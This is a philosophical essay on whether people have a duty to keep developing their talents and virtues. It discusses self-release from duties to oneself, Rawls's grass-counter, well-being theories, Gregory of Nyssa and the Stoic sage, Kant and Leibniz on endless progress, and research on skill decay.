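Muñoz rejects Singer's premise that nobody can release herself from an obligation. A student who enrols in a class must attend and take part until she releases herself by signing the form to drop it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that Hobbes was wrong to think that someone who can free himself is already free. A sovereign who can repeal a law is still subject to it until he does.

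Muñoz tests Hobbes's saying in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊*p* means that *p* is permissible, the saying becomes ◊◊*p* → ◊*p*: if it is permissible to make *p* permissible, then *p* is already permissible. Let *p* be my riding my neighbour Carol's bicycle. I may ask her for permission, and if she gives it, I may ride. But I have not asked, so I may not ride yet. The first half of the formula is true and the second half false, so Hobbes's saying is not a truth of logic. The violinist could therefore have had a duty until she spoke, even though a sentence was enough to end it.

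The violinist has already spoken, so Muñoz saves the duty from contradiction but seems to give her everything she asked for. He even accepts that a duty one can waive so easily gives one no reason to comply, arguing that a reason against doing something cannot depend for its force on one's not doing it. If choosing to stop counts as consenting to stop, the violinist's duty disappears just when she acts against it. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt develop the point about consent in *Wronging Oneself* (2024), where they hold that we have the same basic rights against ourselves as against other people, but normally waive them by deciding to act. I don't wrong myself by pinching my own arm, because in deciding to do it I consent to being pinched.

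In other work, Muñoz uses such duties to defend people against demands for sacrifice. If the violinist's brother wanted her to give up music to run his shop, she could refuse on the ground that she owes herself better. Schaab finds this circular, since the right the violinist cites exists only as long as she declines to waive it. Even if the defence works, it only permits her to develop her talent and doesn't support the friend's claim that she must.

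Schaab thinks a real duty has to give a reason, because we blame people for breaking their duties and it makes no sense to blame someone for doing what she had sufficient reason to do. Schaab's example is Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his contemptuous brother laughs at it, and then blames himself. If destroying the picture had released him from the duty to keep it, he would have nothing to blame himself for.

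So a person must do more than choose to be released. Kanygina requires the person to endorse the release on reflection. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from the duty not to harm himself, but a leading scientist has done so if he weighs the risk and takes the same drug to make a discovery. On Schaab's own account, the release must come from the same point of view as the demand, so a philosopher who owes it to himself to finish a paper cannot release himself just because he would like to play video games.

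Schofield compares a person with a waivable duty to a prisoner who holds the key to her own handcuffs. Schaab answers that such a prisoner is still restrained to some extent, and that releasing oneself is much harder than turning a key. This seems right about the violinist, since a joke to a friend or a bad mood after an audition does not release her. But if she loves music, knows what she would be giving up, and still wants to stop after thinking about it for a year, neither Kanygina nor Schaab gives her a reason to go on. They have defended a duty not to abandon her talent carelessly, which is much weaker than a duty to develop it.

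### The surgeon's hands

Singer's argument does not apply to duties to other people. The surgeon who exercises her hands for her patients' sake cannot release herself from that duty, because only they can release her. Johnson's point about groups does hold here, since no single patient can release her on behalf of everyone else she will operate on. John Stuart Mill thought that society could hold people to self-development only when circumstances also make it a duty to others.

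But the surgeon keeps her skill only as a means to treating people, so the duty ends when nobody needs it any longer. After she retires, she may let it decline. While she works, she owes her patients only as much skill as their operations require, including new techniques when these are safer. This duty doesn't require her to learn Greek or become more patient with her children. If the violinist belongs to a quartet, she owes the other players enough practice to play her part until she leaves. If she has no engagements and has promised nothing to anyone, she may owe no practice.

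A general duty to do good could also require her to develop someone else's abilities instead of her own. Baiasu reports this as one of Johnson's reasons for rejecting a consequentialist basis for self-improvement, which would justify it by its results. If the violinist's hands are slowing down, she may do more good by teaching a gifted girl who cannot afford lessons than by practising. The surgeon has less freedom, because tomorrow's patient needs her hands to be steady and gains nothing if she pays for a student's training instead. She could put the student's training first only if she handed the operation over to someone else.

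Timmermann describes duties to oneself as "desert-island duties", which would still apply to someone cut off from other people forever. Suppose the violinist is shipwrecked and neglects her mind until she can hardly form a plan. If she does wrong, she has no audience to wrong, so she may be wronging herself or failing in a duty she owes to nobody. If she owes the duty to nobody, she has no claim against herself to waive, and her reply to the friend misses the point. But anyone who defends such a duty has to explain why it binds her without appealing to a person she would wrong, and so needs something like Kant's arguments about reason and humanity to succeed.

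Self-release helps the woman of forty less than it helps the violinist. The violinist is giving up one talent and knows fairly well what it is worth, while the woman wants to release herself from ever learning anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consent between people waives a right only if it is informed, voluntary and competent, and that consent to oneself should meet the same conditions if the two cases are alike. A patient who agrees to one operation has not agreed to every operation surgeons may want to perform on her over the next forty years. Similarly, the woman cannot now give informed consent to forty years of ignorance about things she has not yet heard of. She could still consider each new thing as it came up and decline it, and so might learn very little without ever wronging herself.

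## Rawls's man who counts blades of grass, and what flourishing requires

Someone who declines to learn anything more can wrong nobody and still have a worse life than she might have had. Whether her life is worse depends on what makes a life go well. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. He could presumably become a better mathematician, but he would not enjoy it.

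Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for this man, and that a sensible plan for his life would centre on it. Rawls would first suspect that the man was neurotic, perhaps that he had learned early in life to dread company and counted grass to avoid it. The conclusion follows only if the man's nature is to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him. It doesn't cover a teenager who has so far enjoyed only video games, since he may well come to enjoy something else.

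### The Aristotelian Principle

The grass-counter is an exception to what Rawls calls the Aristotelian Principle. According to this principle, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, innate or trained, and enjoy it more as the ability grows or its use becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. Rawls named the principle after Aristotle because he thought Aristotle implied it without stating it.

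Rawls pictures activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one before and some new ones. A guitarist might go from strumming three chords to accompanying singers, and then to improvising. People tend to move up any chain they have started, and the tendency is stronger when they have more ability left to develop and find practice less of a strain.

People also stop developing their skills. As the guitarist improves, she enjoys playing more, but each further step is harder. Rawls assumes that talent has an upper limit while training can keep getting harder without limit, so at some level the burden of more practice equals the gain, and she stops trying to improve. People stop sooner if continuing would use up time they need for something they prefer. This is why hardly anyone works at perfecting how they tie their shoelaces, though a prisoner with nothing else to do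 might.

The principle implies that a sensible person will stop improving at most of what she does, even though it looks like a reason to keep improving. If the woman of forty has reached the balancing point in everything, the principle gives her no reason to go further. She would have to reconsider only if something changed, for example if she retired and had her afternoons free.

Rawls defines a person's good as the plan of life he would choose if he knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully about the consequences. We need facts about people to work out what they would choose, so Rawls treats the Aristotelian Principle as one of these facts, a psychological tendency. It helps to explain why most of us would give knowledge and skilled work a large place in our lives. If it is false of somebody, the definition still applies to him, and his good may be counting grass. Rawls thinks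 natural selection probably favoured creatures with this tendency, but he says that such an explanation would not justify it. On his view, a man who lacks the tendency is unusual but has not failed at anything.

Rawls's evidence is informal. He mentions the play of children and animals, and how games and religious devotions grow more intricate almost without end. But a few enthusiasts can make a game more intricate while most players improve little after their first year. His examples therefore give more support to the claim that people enjoy using their skills than to the claim that they usually want to keep adding to them.

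### What the grass-counter loses by stopping

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* divides theories of what is good for a person into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and treats perfectionism as one way to explain what belongs on the list. Suppose the grass-counter stops developing at fifty. He learns no more mathematics and stops looking for better ways to count.

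A hedonist judges a life by its balance of pleasure over pain. Mathematics never gave the man any pleasure, so he loses nothing by not developing it further. He loses by not improving his counting only if counting more skillfully would have given him more pleasure. If Rawls is right about most other people, they would lose some pleasure by stopping before the balancing point, but not by stopping at it. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that people who have experienced both kinds can tell which are better. On Mill's view, the man would miss a better kind of pleasure if he could enjoy mathematics, but Rawls stipulates that he can't.

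On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. More refined versions count only what he would want if fully informed. In the encyclopedia's version of the case, a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If she is not neurotic, a desire theorist must accept that this is the best life for her and that she loses nothing by neglecting mathematics.

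The requirement to be informed does give some people a reason to learn. The encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could become a cook or a gardener, but he chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what those lives are like. He might have been better off outside the monastery. However, a desire theorist cannot say that a person gains whenever he acquires a new desire and satisfies it. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. Taking it would give him many more satisfied desires, yet it hardly seems to improve his life. So learning to love opera is not a gain merely because it creates a new desire that the local opera house can satisfy.

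Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, the grass-counter's life already looks poor, since he seems to have no friends, and it may get poorer if he stops learning. But every day he learns how many blades of grass there are in another square. If that knowledge doesn't count, the theorist has to say which knowledge is worth having and whether a person can have enough of it. Some theorists also hold that a good benefits someone only if he enjoys or wants it, and on this hybrid view, learning more mathematics would not benefit the grass-counter.

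Perfectionists who start from human nature have the clearest reason to say that the grass-counter loses something. Aristotle argued that what is good for a thing depends on its characteristic activity. For human beings that activity is exercising reason, so the human good is to exercise reason well, in accordance with the virtues. The usual objection is that this confuses being a good human being with having a life that is good for oneself. The grass-counter can agree that he is a poor example of a human being and still ask why being a good one would make him better off. Aristotle also describes virtuous and vicious lives in detail, but these descriptions will not move a man who has no wish to be noble.

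Thomas Hurka's version is more demanding than Aristotle's argument. Robb (2017), in *The Nature and Value of Talent*, reports Hurka's view that a gifted scientist's talent is the finest thing about her, and that she should work harder at it than at anything else. Hurka thinks people should develop every part of their nature as far as they can, in reasonable balance, and that this duty is stronger for those with greater talents. By this standard, the grass-counter's paid work improves his life more than his hobby does, and he loses something by not getting better at mathematics, even if he would hate every hour of it.

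Robb doubts that developing a talent is always the best way to develop human nature. Freya, who has a gift for the violin, needs only half an hour of easy practice a day, while Claire, who has no gift for it, needs two hours of hard practice to reach the same level. Claire has to learn patience and find out how she learns, so she may be developing her practical reason more than Freya is. The grass-counter might likewise develop his practical reason more by learning to talk to strangers than by proving another theorem.

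Robb also uses a case from Wayne Sumner, in which a talented philosopher realises that he is miserable and dreads continuing his career. He is not lazy, and he has thought about what he values. Robb concludes that developing a talent is good for a person only if he endorses the commitments it requires, or would endorse them under the best conditions for deciding. This seems right about the philosopher. The monk could also meet this condition, since he might endorse another life if he knew about it. The grass-counter might not endorse mathematics under any conditions, and a perfectionist who still recommends it has to explain in what sense it would be good *for him*.

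### Having, exercising and increasing a capacity

A perfectionist who praises "development" may mean having a capacity, using it, or improving it. A surgeon has her skill while she is asleep, uses it when she operates, and improves it when she learns a new technique.

Most arguments from flourishing support having and exercising knowledge and virtues, but not continuing to develop them. Aristotle concludes that the good life consists in using reason well, and a judge who has decided cases wisely for twenty years does that whether or not she has become wiser in the last ten. The standard arguments against hedonism have the same limit. In one, a soul waiting to be born must choose between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, which has faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster's was. This suggests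 that we value capacities an oyster lacks, but the human in the story doesn't have to keep improving.

Robert Nozick's experience machine gives its user any experience he likes, such as writing a great novel, while he is only plugged in. Nozick thought using it would be a big mistake because we want to do things and be a certain way, not just feel as if we do and are. A novelist whose tenth book is only as good as her fifth is still really doing something, so she has what the machine's user lacks.

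Rawls thinks self-respect is perhaps the most important of the goods that everyone needs, and that it depends partly on using one's abilities. When a person's activities do not draw on her abilities in an interesting way, they seem dull and give her no sense of competence. The standard is relative to each person's own gifts, so a village choir can support its members' self-respect as well as an opera company can. But an alto who sings demanding music every week at the level she reached years ago is still using her ability, and her lack of improvement need not make her feel incompetent.

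In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) includes the achievement of difficult goals among the goods that perfectionists have traditionally recognised. Difficult goals can require a person to improve, but they don't always. An experienced mountaineer, for example, can climb hard mountains for fifteen years without becoming a better climber.

Knowledge is a partial exception. A historian who exercises her curiosity in an archive learns something, even if she becomes no better at research, because the purpose of curiosity is to find things out. The woman of forty has resolved to learn nothing, so she has given up exercising her curiosity as well as increasing it. If flourishing includes the use of theoretical reason, she loses something she would have kept had she resolved only to become no more skilled. But she would regain it by following the news with interest or reading about birds, without getting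 better at either.

### Two lives of equal total

Even Hurka's demand for the fullest possible development does not make growth valuable for its own sake. If what counts is how fully a person realises her nature over a lifetime, it is better for her to reach a high level early and stay there than to reach it late. Anyone who argues for growth itself has to show that getting better adds value beyond that of the levels a person passes through. Leibniz thought that happiness consists in progress. David Velleman's work on the shape of a life is the best modern support for this idea, although he was not writing about self-development.

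Suppose we score a person's well-being in four equal periods. One life goes 2, 4, 6, 8 and another goes 8, 6, 4, 2. Both add up to 20, so if a life is worth the sum of its parts, they are equally good. On this view, raising the last score in the falling life from 2 to 3 would make it the better life, which Larry Temkin finds hard to accept. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) thinks most people would prefer a life that improves to one that deteriorates, even when both contain the same amount of momentary well-being. He claims only that this preference is reasonable, whereas it would be a mistake if well-being were additive.

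Velleman adds that when we read the opening chapters of a biography, we do not think a happy childhood has already added fifteen good years to the life's total, or a wretched one has limited how well the life can turn out. Yet on the additive view, each year of suffering permanently lowers the best total a person can reach.

The comparison shows a dislike of decline, but to test whether stagnation is also bad, we need a life that levels off. A life of 2, 6, 6, 6 also adds up to 20. It starts badly, quickly reaches a good level and stays there. It is much less obviously worse than 2, 4, 6, 8, and someone could sensibly prefer it because the good years begin sooner. A life of 5, 5, 5, 5 may seem a little flat beside the rising one, but few people would call it a failure.

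The scores also measure well-being, not ability. A carpenter's life may get better over thirty years because his debts shrink and his daughter moves back to town, while his skill stays the same. A pianist may play better every year while growing lonelier. Even if rising well-being has a value of its own, it doesn't follow that rising skill or knowledge does.

Velleman thinks the value lies in how events are related in the story of a life, not in the slope itself. He suspects that a politician who could choose ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, would not care which. The politician would care if he learned that the later success would end a long struggle and the earlier one would come just before a collapse. He would also prefer winning an election after years of work to winning the lottery and retiring, even if both left him equally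 well off from day to day, because the election would make the earlier work worthwhile.

One of Velleman's examples does support a kind of development. A man who suffers a misfortune can learn from it, or he can learn something from an encyclopedia. The two lessons may be equally useful at the time, but only the first makes the misfortune part of his progress and so redeems it. If the woman of forty keeps her resolution, and a friendship later ends because of something she did, she will be unable to redeem the loss in this way. The example gives her a reason to learn when things have gone wrong, but no reason to keep improving when they have gone well.

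### Objections to valuing the slope

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, compares two weekends to test whether an upward slope in well-being is good in itself. On one, a man enjoys a football game on Friday, drinks too much, feels terrible on Saturday and is only a little better on Sunday. On the other, he is ill on Friday from drinking the night before, slightly better on Saturday, and well enough on Sunday to enjoy the game. The highs and lows are equal, and Dorsey thinks it makes very little difference which weekend he has. Yet if an upward slope were good in itself, the weekend that ends with the game would be better. Joshua Glasgow, who holds that gains are good and losses bad in themselves, accepts this conclusion. Dorsey instead treats an upward slope as only a sign of something valuable, typically success in a long-term project. If he is right, a woman who completes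 her great work at thirty-five and then coasts may have as good a life as one who completes it at seventy.

*It's Not the Slope that Matters* explains the preference for rising lives differently. At any moment we want good things ahead of us and bad things behind us. A rising life satisfies both wishes, but it isn't better as a whole, because it lacks as much good early on as a falling life loses later. The paper also describes a genie who offers to replace five years of past suffering with five happy years. It would be strange for a person who is happy now to refuse because her life would no longer slope upward.

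The genie case shows that the shape of a life matters less than how good its years are. Shape may still matter, because the genie also raises total happiness, and Glasgow can say that the extra happiness outweighs the loss of an upward slope. That reply is fair, but it does little to help a defender of constant growth, who would have to tell people to care about a value that is outweighed whenever something else is at stake.

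Hedonists reply more simply that if the woman with the rising life looks back with pride in old age, that pride is part of her well-being in the last period, and we should already have counted it in the 8. If she never notices the slope, it is hard to see how it benefits her. In a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, Richard Kraut holds that the story of a life affects how well it goes only when it affects the person's experience. This seems too strict in some cases, since a scientist whose life's work turns out after her death to have been right has arguably had a better life than she knew. But her case doesn't show that the slope matters, because her work would be right however early she had finished it.

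### Choosing another good life

Developing a talent takes time that a person could spend on something else. Robb describes Mandy, who is gifted at writing, tennis and memorising sequences of numbers, but can develop only one of these gifts. A perfectionist would ask which one would most fully develop her human nature, but Robb thinks most of us would ask which she wants to develop and which fits the life she values.

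Mandy might also choose none of them. Suppose a gifted runner has trained seriously for a year and knows what she would have to give up for an Olympic career. She decides to look after her father's orchard and keep her evenings for her friends. She hasn't failed to reason. Rawls allows that several plans of life may be better than all of a person's other plans, without any one of them being better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism similarly allows that friendship and understanding may both be objective goods even if we can't rank a life rich in one above a life rich in the other. If her life at the orchard would be as good as an Olympic career, or the two can't be compared, she can rationally choose not to pursue running.

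A defender of the duty can answer that people are bad at judging whether their alternatives are equal, and that someone who was afraid of losing might also say "I preferred a quiet life." This is true, and it gives the runner a reason to examine her motives. We may think less of her if she declined out of fear. But a bad motive for declining does not show that she had a duty to accept, just as a man who refuses a second drink out of snobbery had no duty to drink it.

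The woman of forty has made no such comparison because she does not know what she is giving up, the same problem as with informed consent. Her resolution also breaks one of Rawls's principles of rational choice, which is to postpone. If we may later want any of several things and don't yet know which, we should keep them all open, other things being equal.

### From a good to a duty

Even if becoming a better mathematician would improve the grass-counter's life, it doesn't follow that he has a duty to become one. Many people would be better off taking a holiday, but nobody thinks they have a duty to take one. The *Well-Being* entry observes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can believe that philosophy is far better for people than television and still believe that nobody may interfere with those who watch television all day.

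Perfectionists usually fill the gap with a duty to do what one can to lead a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives two kinds of duty from it: not to damage one's capacity for a good life, and to use that capacity instead of devoting oneself entirely to idleness and pleasure. Both would hold whether or not a person wanted to comply. The entry considers it secondary whether they are called moral duties or simply reasons that do not depend on what one wants.

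That question matters more than the entry suggests. A reason can count in favour of something without making it wrong to do otherwise, and a person usually has more good reasons than she can act on. The runner had reasons to run and reasons to tend the orchard. If each reason to pursue something good were a duty, she would have failed in one whatever she did, but if her duty is only to lead some good life or other, she can fulfil it by tending the orchard.

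It is also not obvious that a person has a duty to perfect himself. *Perfection, happiness, and duties to self* (Jeske, 1996) reverses Kant and argues that we have duties to promote our own happiness and other people's perfection. On that view, the man who counts blades of grass may have a duty to keep counting because it makes him happy, and his neighbours may have a duty to interest him in something better.

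Crisp (2006) points out that the belief in a duty to fulfil one's talents often comes from a religious view on which we serve a divine purpose and are under God's command, or even belong to God. On that view, the man owes his mathematics to God. Without it, anyone who tells him he has this duty must explain why he may not pass up his own good. Mill's liberty principle, as Crisp explains it, rules out even moral pressure on people for their own benefit, and Crisp doubts whether someone who suffers for her art will be better off if guilt or shame drives her to it. A friend who thinks the woman of forty would enjoy Italian can tell her so and lend her a grammar book, but he needs some reason besides the enjoyment to tell her that she must learn it.

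## Gregory of Nyssa's Moses and the Stoic sage, or whether virtue can be finished

If a judge can live well without growing any wiser, perhaps a person can also become completely virtuous. The Stoics, a school of philosophers in ancient Greece and Rome, thought that a perfectly wise person, whom they called the sage, would be completely virtuous. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, thought that nobody ever could be, and that anyone who stops growing in virtue has begun to turn bad.

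### Why Gregory's Moses keeps climbing

Gregory wrote *The Life of Moses* for a young monk who had asked him what the perfect life is. He treats the events of Moses's life as stages of a spiritual ascent. Moses sees the burning bush, climbs Mount Sinai into thick darkness, and learns there that he cannot know God's nature directly. He keeps longing to see God, and Gregory says that Moses receives what he longs for because the longing never ends.

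The main argument comes at the start of the book, in a passage that Foster and Smith include in their anthology *Devotional Classics*. It has four steps:

1. Nothing good has a limit in its own nature. Only its opposite limits it, as death limits life and darkness limits light.
2. So only evil could limit goodness.
3. God is goodness itself and has no opposite, so God's goodness is unlimited.
4. Whoever pursues virtue shares in God's goodness and wants more of it. There is always more, so this desire has no stopping place.

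Gregory concludes that nobody can complete virtue. He adds that "stopping in the race of virtue marks the beginning of the race of evil," just as the end of life is the beginning of death. He does not think this should make anyone despair, because human perfection may consist in growing better. He admits that he cannot show in his own life what he recommends. *The Contest* (2015) questions whether he presents anyone as having won a total victory, and suggests that even his Moses is more an allegory than an example.

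Gregory's comparison with death uses "stopping" in two senses. Death ends a life, but a person who stops becoming more patient is still patient, just as a runner who stops gets no nearer to the finish but doesn't start running backwards.

Gregory's other works contain a premise that would close this gap. *Eros and Distance* (Cvetkovic, 2021) explains that Gregory thought God created things out of nothing, and that because they began with a change, they can never keep still. They move either towards the fullness of being, which is good, or back towards nothing, which is evil. On this view, a person who isn't getting better must be getting worse. In a passage from *On Perfection* that appears in First Things' *Nyssa on perfection*, Gregory tells his readers not to be distressed by their changeable nature, since it also allows them to improve every day.

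But people change in many ways that make them neither better nor worse. A woman who stops volunteering at a food bank and starts volunteering at a hospice may be exactly as generous as before. Gregory would have to show that every change makes a person better or worse, and the doctrine that God made us out of nothing doesn't show this, even to someone who accepts it.

Gregory also thought that evil is finite, because it is only an absence of good. Someone who keeps moving away from the good will eventually reach the end of evil and, because she cannot stop there either, will turn back. So even if stopping begins a decline, on his view the decline is not permanent.

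Gregory even praises one kind of standing still. God tells Moses to stand on a rock, and Gregory takes this to mean that people climb better the more firmly they stand in goodness. He compares a person without this footing to a man walking up a sand dune, who takes long strides but slides back down. Gregory therefore has nothing against a settled character, but he objects to being satisfied with it.

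The fourth step also has a problem, because a limited creature might take in all the goodness it can hold. *Imagine That* (2016) compares the soul to a glass that can be full even under a limitless ocean. Gregory answers that practising virtue enlarges our capacity for it, as if the glass grew whenever it filled. This happens to some extent. A father who has learned to listen to his own children, for example, may find it easier to listen to a difficult colleague. But such cases don't show that the capacity grows forever. *Imagine That* tries several ways of making literal sense of endless growth and finds none that works, though it leaves open that someone may yet find one.

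### The sage has nothing to add

The Stoics thought that virtue does not come in degrees. Diogenes Laertius, who wrote lives of the Greek philosophers, reports their view that a person must be either just or unjust, as a stick must be either straight or crooked. The Roman Stoic Seneca added that nothing can be straighter than straight, and that if a thing can still grow, it is not yet perfect. Gregory thought nearly the opposite, that a human being is perfect only while growing.

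In Cicero's dialogue *On Ends*, the Stoic spokesman Cato denies that a happy life becomes better by lasting longer. If the merit of a shoe is that it fits the foot, he says, then a larger shoe is no better than a smaller one. A sage who lives another twenty years goes on acting wisely, but his life is no happier. He could presumably still learn Egyptian or the road to Corinth, because the Stoics did not think he knew every fact, but he can't improve his judgement about how to live.

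If a sage is possible, someone can stop improving without declining, just as a straight stick doesn't bend merely because it can't get any straighter. But the Stoics disagreed about whether a sage could lose his virtue in some other way. According to Diogenes, Cleanthes thought a sage could not, because a sage's grasp of the truth is too secure, while Chrysippus thought that drunkenness or melancholy could take his virtue away. If Chrysippus was right, a sage still has reason to protect his virtue, even though he cannot improve it.

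None of this would excuse the woman of forty who resolves to learn nothing more. Seneca thought that a truly good man, like the phoenix, might appear once in five hundred years, and the Stoics counted everyone else as vicious. Cato compares them to swimmers under water, who can no more breathe just below the surface than at the bottom. The Stoics would therefore give her no credit for ordinary decency, and Gregory would tell her that no amount of virtue is enough. To defend her, someone would have to say that virtue comes in degrees and that a degree short of the highest is acceptable, both of which most people probably believe.

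### Leibniz on dullness and Kant on sinking

Gregory's case for endless progress depends on what God is like, but Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz also had a psychological one. In *On the Continually Increasing Perfection of the World*, a short note from about 1690, Leibniz (2014) says that if he stayed in the same state, however elevated, he would feel stupor rather than pleasure. He concludes that happiness requires perpetual progress to new pleasures and perfections. He repeated the point in *Principles of Nature and Grace*, saying that a complete joy, with nothing left to desire, would dull the mind.

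The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Ethics* explains why Leibniz thought we could always make such progress. He defined pleasure as the perception of perfection, and he thought the universe is so well ordered that there is no end to the pleasure we can find in understanding it.

This is a good argument for variety, but a person can have variety without getting better at anything. A gardener whose skill has stopped improving can still grow different tulips each spring, and a doctor who is no better than she was ten years ago still meets new patients. The argument also concerns happiness, not virtue, so a monk whose mind had grown dull might be just as honest as before.

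Leibniz was unsure whether everything could progress together. In some texts he says that the whole universe keeps developing, and in another that its total perfection probably stays the same while its parts exchange it. The commentator Brandon Look reads him as committed to a conservation law, under which one being gains perfection only if another loses as much. If that were true, a being could fulfill a duty to grow without end only if others lost perfection. In 1715, the year before he died, Leibniz wrote that he could not prove by reason alone whether nature improves or always stays equally perfect.

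Kant based his argument for endless progress on what duty demands. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:122), he says that the moral law requires holiness, a will that conforms to the law completely, and that no rational being in the world of the senses can have this at any moment of its existence. He reasons that holiness must be possible because the law requires it. He concludes that it is possible only as endless progress towards complete conformity, and that we must therefore assume that the soul is immortal.

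Someone who approaches holiness forever never becomes holy, and so never does what the law requires. Kant replies that God, who is outside time, sees this endless progress as a whole. People who do not believe in such a God can still accept the more modest claim that we should keep approaching an ideal we cannot reach.

Kant comes closer to Gregory in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (6:409), where he says that virtue unavoidably sinks if it is not rising. His reason is that our inclinations always affect us, so adopting principles once and for all is never enough, and in a sense we always have to start again from the beginning.

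This shows that we must keep making an effort, but not that the effort must make us better. A man who has been sober for ten years may need the same resolve every Friday evening, and may keep finding it without becoming more temperate. Kant could reply that each refusal to drink counts as a rise, since virtue begins again each time. But then "rising" only means choosing well again, which the judge does whenever she decides a case fairly.

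A more practical reason to aim higher is that the swimmer cannot measure the current, so she will sometimes fall behind if she tries only to keep level. A sensible person might therefore try to be a little more honest than she thinks she needs to be. This uncertainty gives her a reason to keep a margin of safety, but not to widen it every year.

### How much is left to gain

Gregory and Kant both think that improvement is always possible, but we can conclude less from this than it seems. Suppose we could score a person's goodness, and one woman's score rises by a point a year. Whenever she stops improving, she gives up gains that have no upper bound.

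Another woman's score after *n* years is 1 − 1/2^*n*, or 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. She can always improve too, because her score never reaches 1, but each year she closes only half the remaining gap. After ten years her score is 1 − 1/1024, so she can gain less than 0.001 more even if she goes on forever.

So a person who stops always gives up some possible improvement, though it may be small. Stopping doesn't by itself lower either woman's score. If the first stops at 7, we would need some further fact about people to conclude that she would slip to 6.

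Gregory seems to have something like the first series in mind, because he thinks God's goodness is infinite and our share in it can keep growing. Kant's picture has an upper limit, like the second series, although he never suggests that we approach it so fast. The answer may also differ from one virtue to another. A bookkeeper who never falsifies an account and is hardly ever tempted to has little room to improve in that kind of honesty. She may have much more room to improve in understanding other people, since the next person she meets may be unlike anyone she has known.

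*Imagine That* offers humility as a virtue in which we can at least imagine endless progress. A monk takes no pride in having mastered his desires, then takes no pride in taking no pride, and so on. But by the third or fourth step it is hard to see what he would do differently, so his progress looks more like the second series than the first.

When the remaining gain is small, other things can matter more. If the second woman would need a hundred hours of self-examination to gain half of the last thousandth she lacks, she would do better to spend them with a sick neighbour. A Stoic could not accept this, because on his view she still lacks virtue at 0.999 and only the last thousandth counts. Few parents would say their son lacked virtue because he had told one small lie all year.

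### Whether a good person still tries to improve

Robert Johnson defends a duty of self-improvement but has pointed out how badly it fits some accounts of virtue. Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an act is right if it is what a fully virtuous person would characteristically do. Suppose a habitual liar tries to reform by writing down every lie he tells. This seems right for him, but a completely honest person would have no lies to write down. Stichter (2010) sets out the problem in *Virtues, Skills, and Right Action*. The sceptic can also use it to argue that only people with faults need a disposition to improve, so a fully virtuous person would not have one.

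Several philosophers have tried to accommodate the liar's list. Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes defining right action by the virtuous person's reasons instead of her acts. *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* makes the odder suggestion that keeping the list is wrong but still a good thing to do. These proposals may help with the liar's case, but they don't give the sage a reason to improve.

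A better reply to the sceptic begins with an idea Julia Annas has done much to revive, that a virtue is like a practical skill. According to a review of her book *Intelligent Virtue* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Annas thinks virtues and skills both involve a need to learn and a "drive to aspire". Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, adds that on her account virtue is more than a routine. A generous person doesn't have to think through every step, but she still acts with intelligence, as a good pianist does.

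It is less clear what someone would aspire to once she has the virtue. Annas (2023) describes a virtuous person as one who does the generous thing readily and with pleasure, with no reluctance to overcome. If she already acts this way whenever generosity is called for, she seems to have no room left to become more generous.

Stichter gives three reasons to think she would still want to improve. The first draws on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who distinguish simple skills such as driving from difficult ones such as music, which people master only if they keep wanting to get better. If virtue is a difficult skill, a virtuous person has spent decades wanting to improve, and this motive would not vanish when she succeeded. The second is that she may not realise she has succeeded, since "I have no need of improvement" is the sort of thought she has learned to avoid. The third is that people lose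 skills they do not practise, so she has to work to keep her virtue.

The first two reasons explain why she would probably keep trying, but not why she would need to. Similarly, a man who saved hard to pay off his mortgage may keep saving afterwards even though he no longer owes money. The third reason does give her something to do, but it only requires her to exercise her virtue, not to increase it. Stichter thinks it makes little sense to commit to maintaining an excellence without also committing to achieving it. But a retired runner who trains twice a week to stay fit seems to do that, and her training makes sense.

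### What happens to unused abilities

People often confuse Gregory's claim that stopping is the beginning of vice with the claim that unused abilities decay. Gregory's claim is about what vice is. If it is true, a woman who stops improving on Monday has already gone wrong, even if she dies on Tuesday before any of her abilities decay. The claim about decay is causal, and researchers can test it.

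Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned a skill and then did not use it. The loss of skill, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), was 0.01 straight after training and 1.4 after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that gap scored lower than about 92% of people had at the end of training. People lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tests of accuracy than on tests of speed.

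*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports, but it covers only skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, in speed after about 13 months, and in measures that mixed the two after about 11 months. Someone who learns to give injections precisely in spring, and then gives none, might lose half of that improvement by late autumn.

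The evidence that unused skills decay is strong, at least for skills that people have learned fairly recently. We can't assume the same of virtues, because 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed came from laboratory studies, and people don't learn virtues such as courage in a laboratory. Arthur and colleagues also note that earlier reviews found the best protection against forgetting is to practise well beyond the point of first getting something right. A woman who has told the truth for thirty years has had a lot of that practice, so her honesty may fade far more slowly than a task she learned for an experiment.

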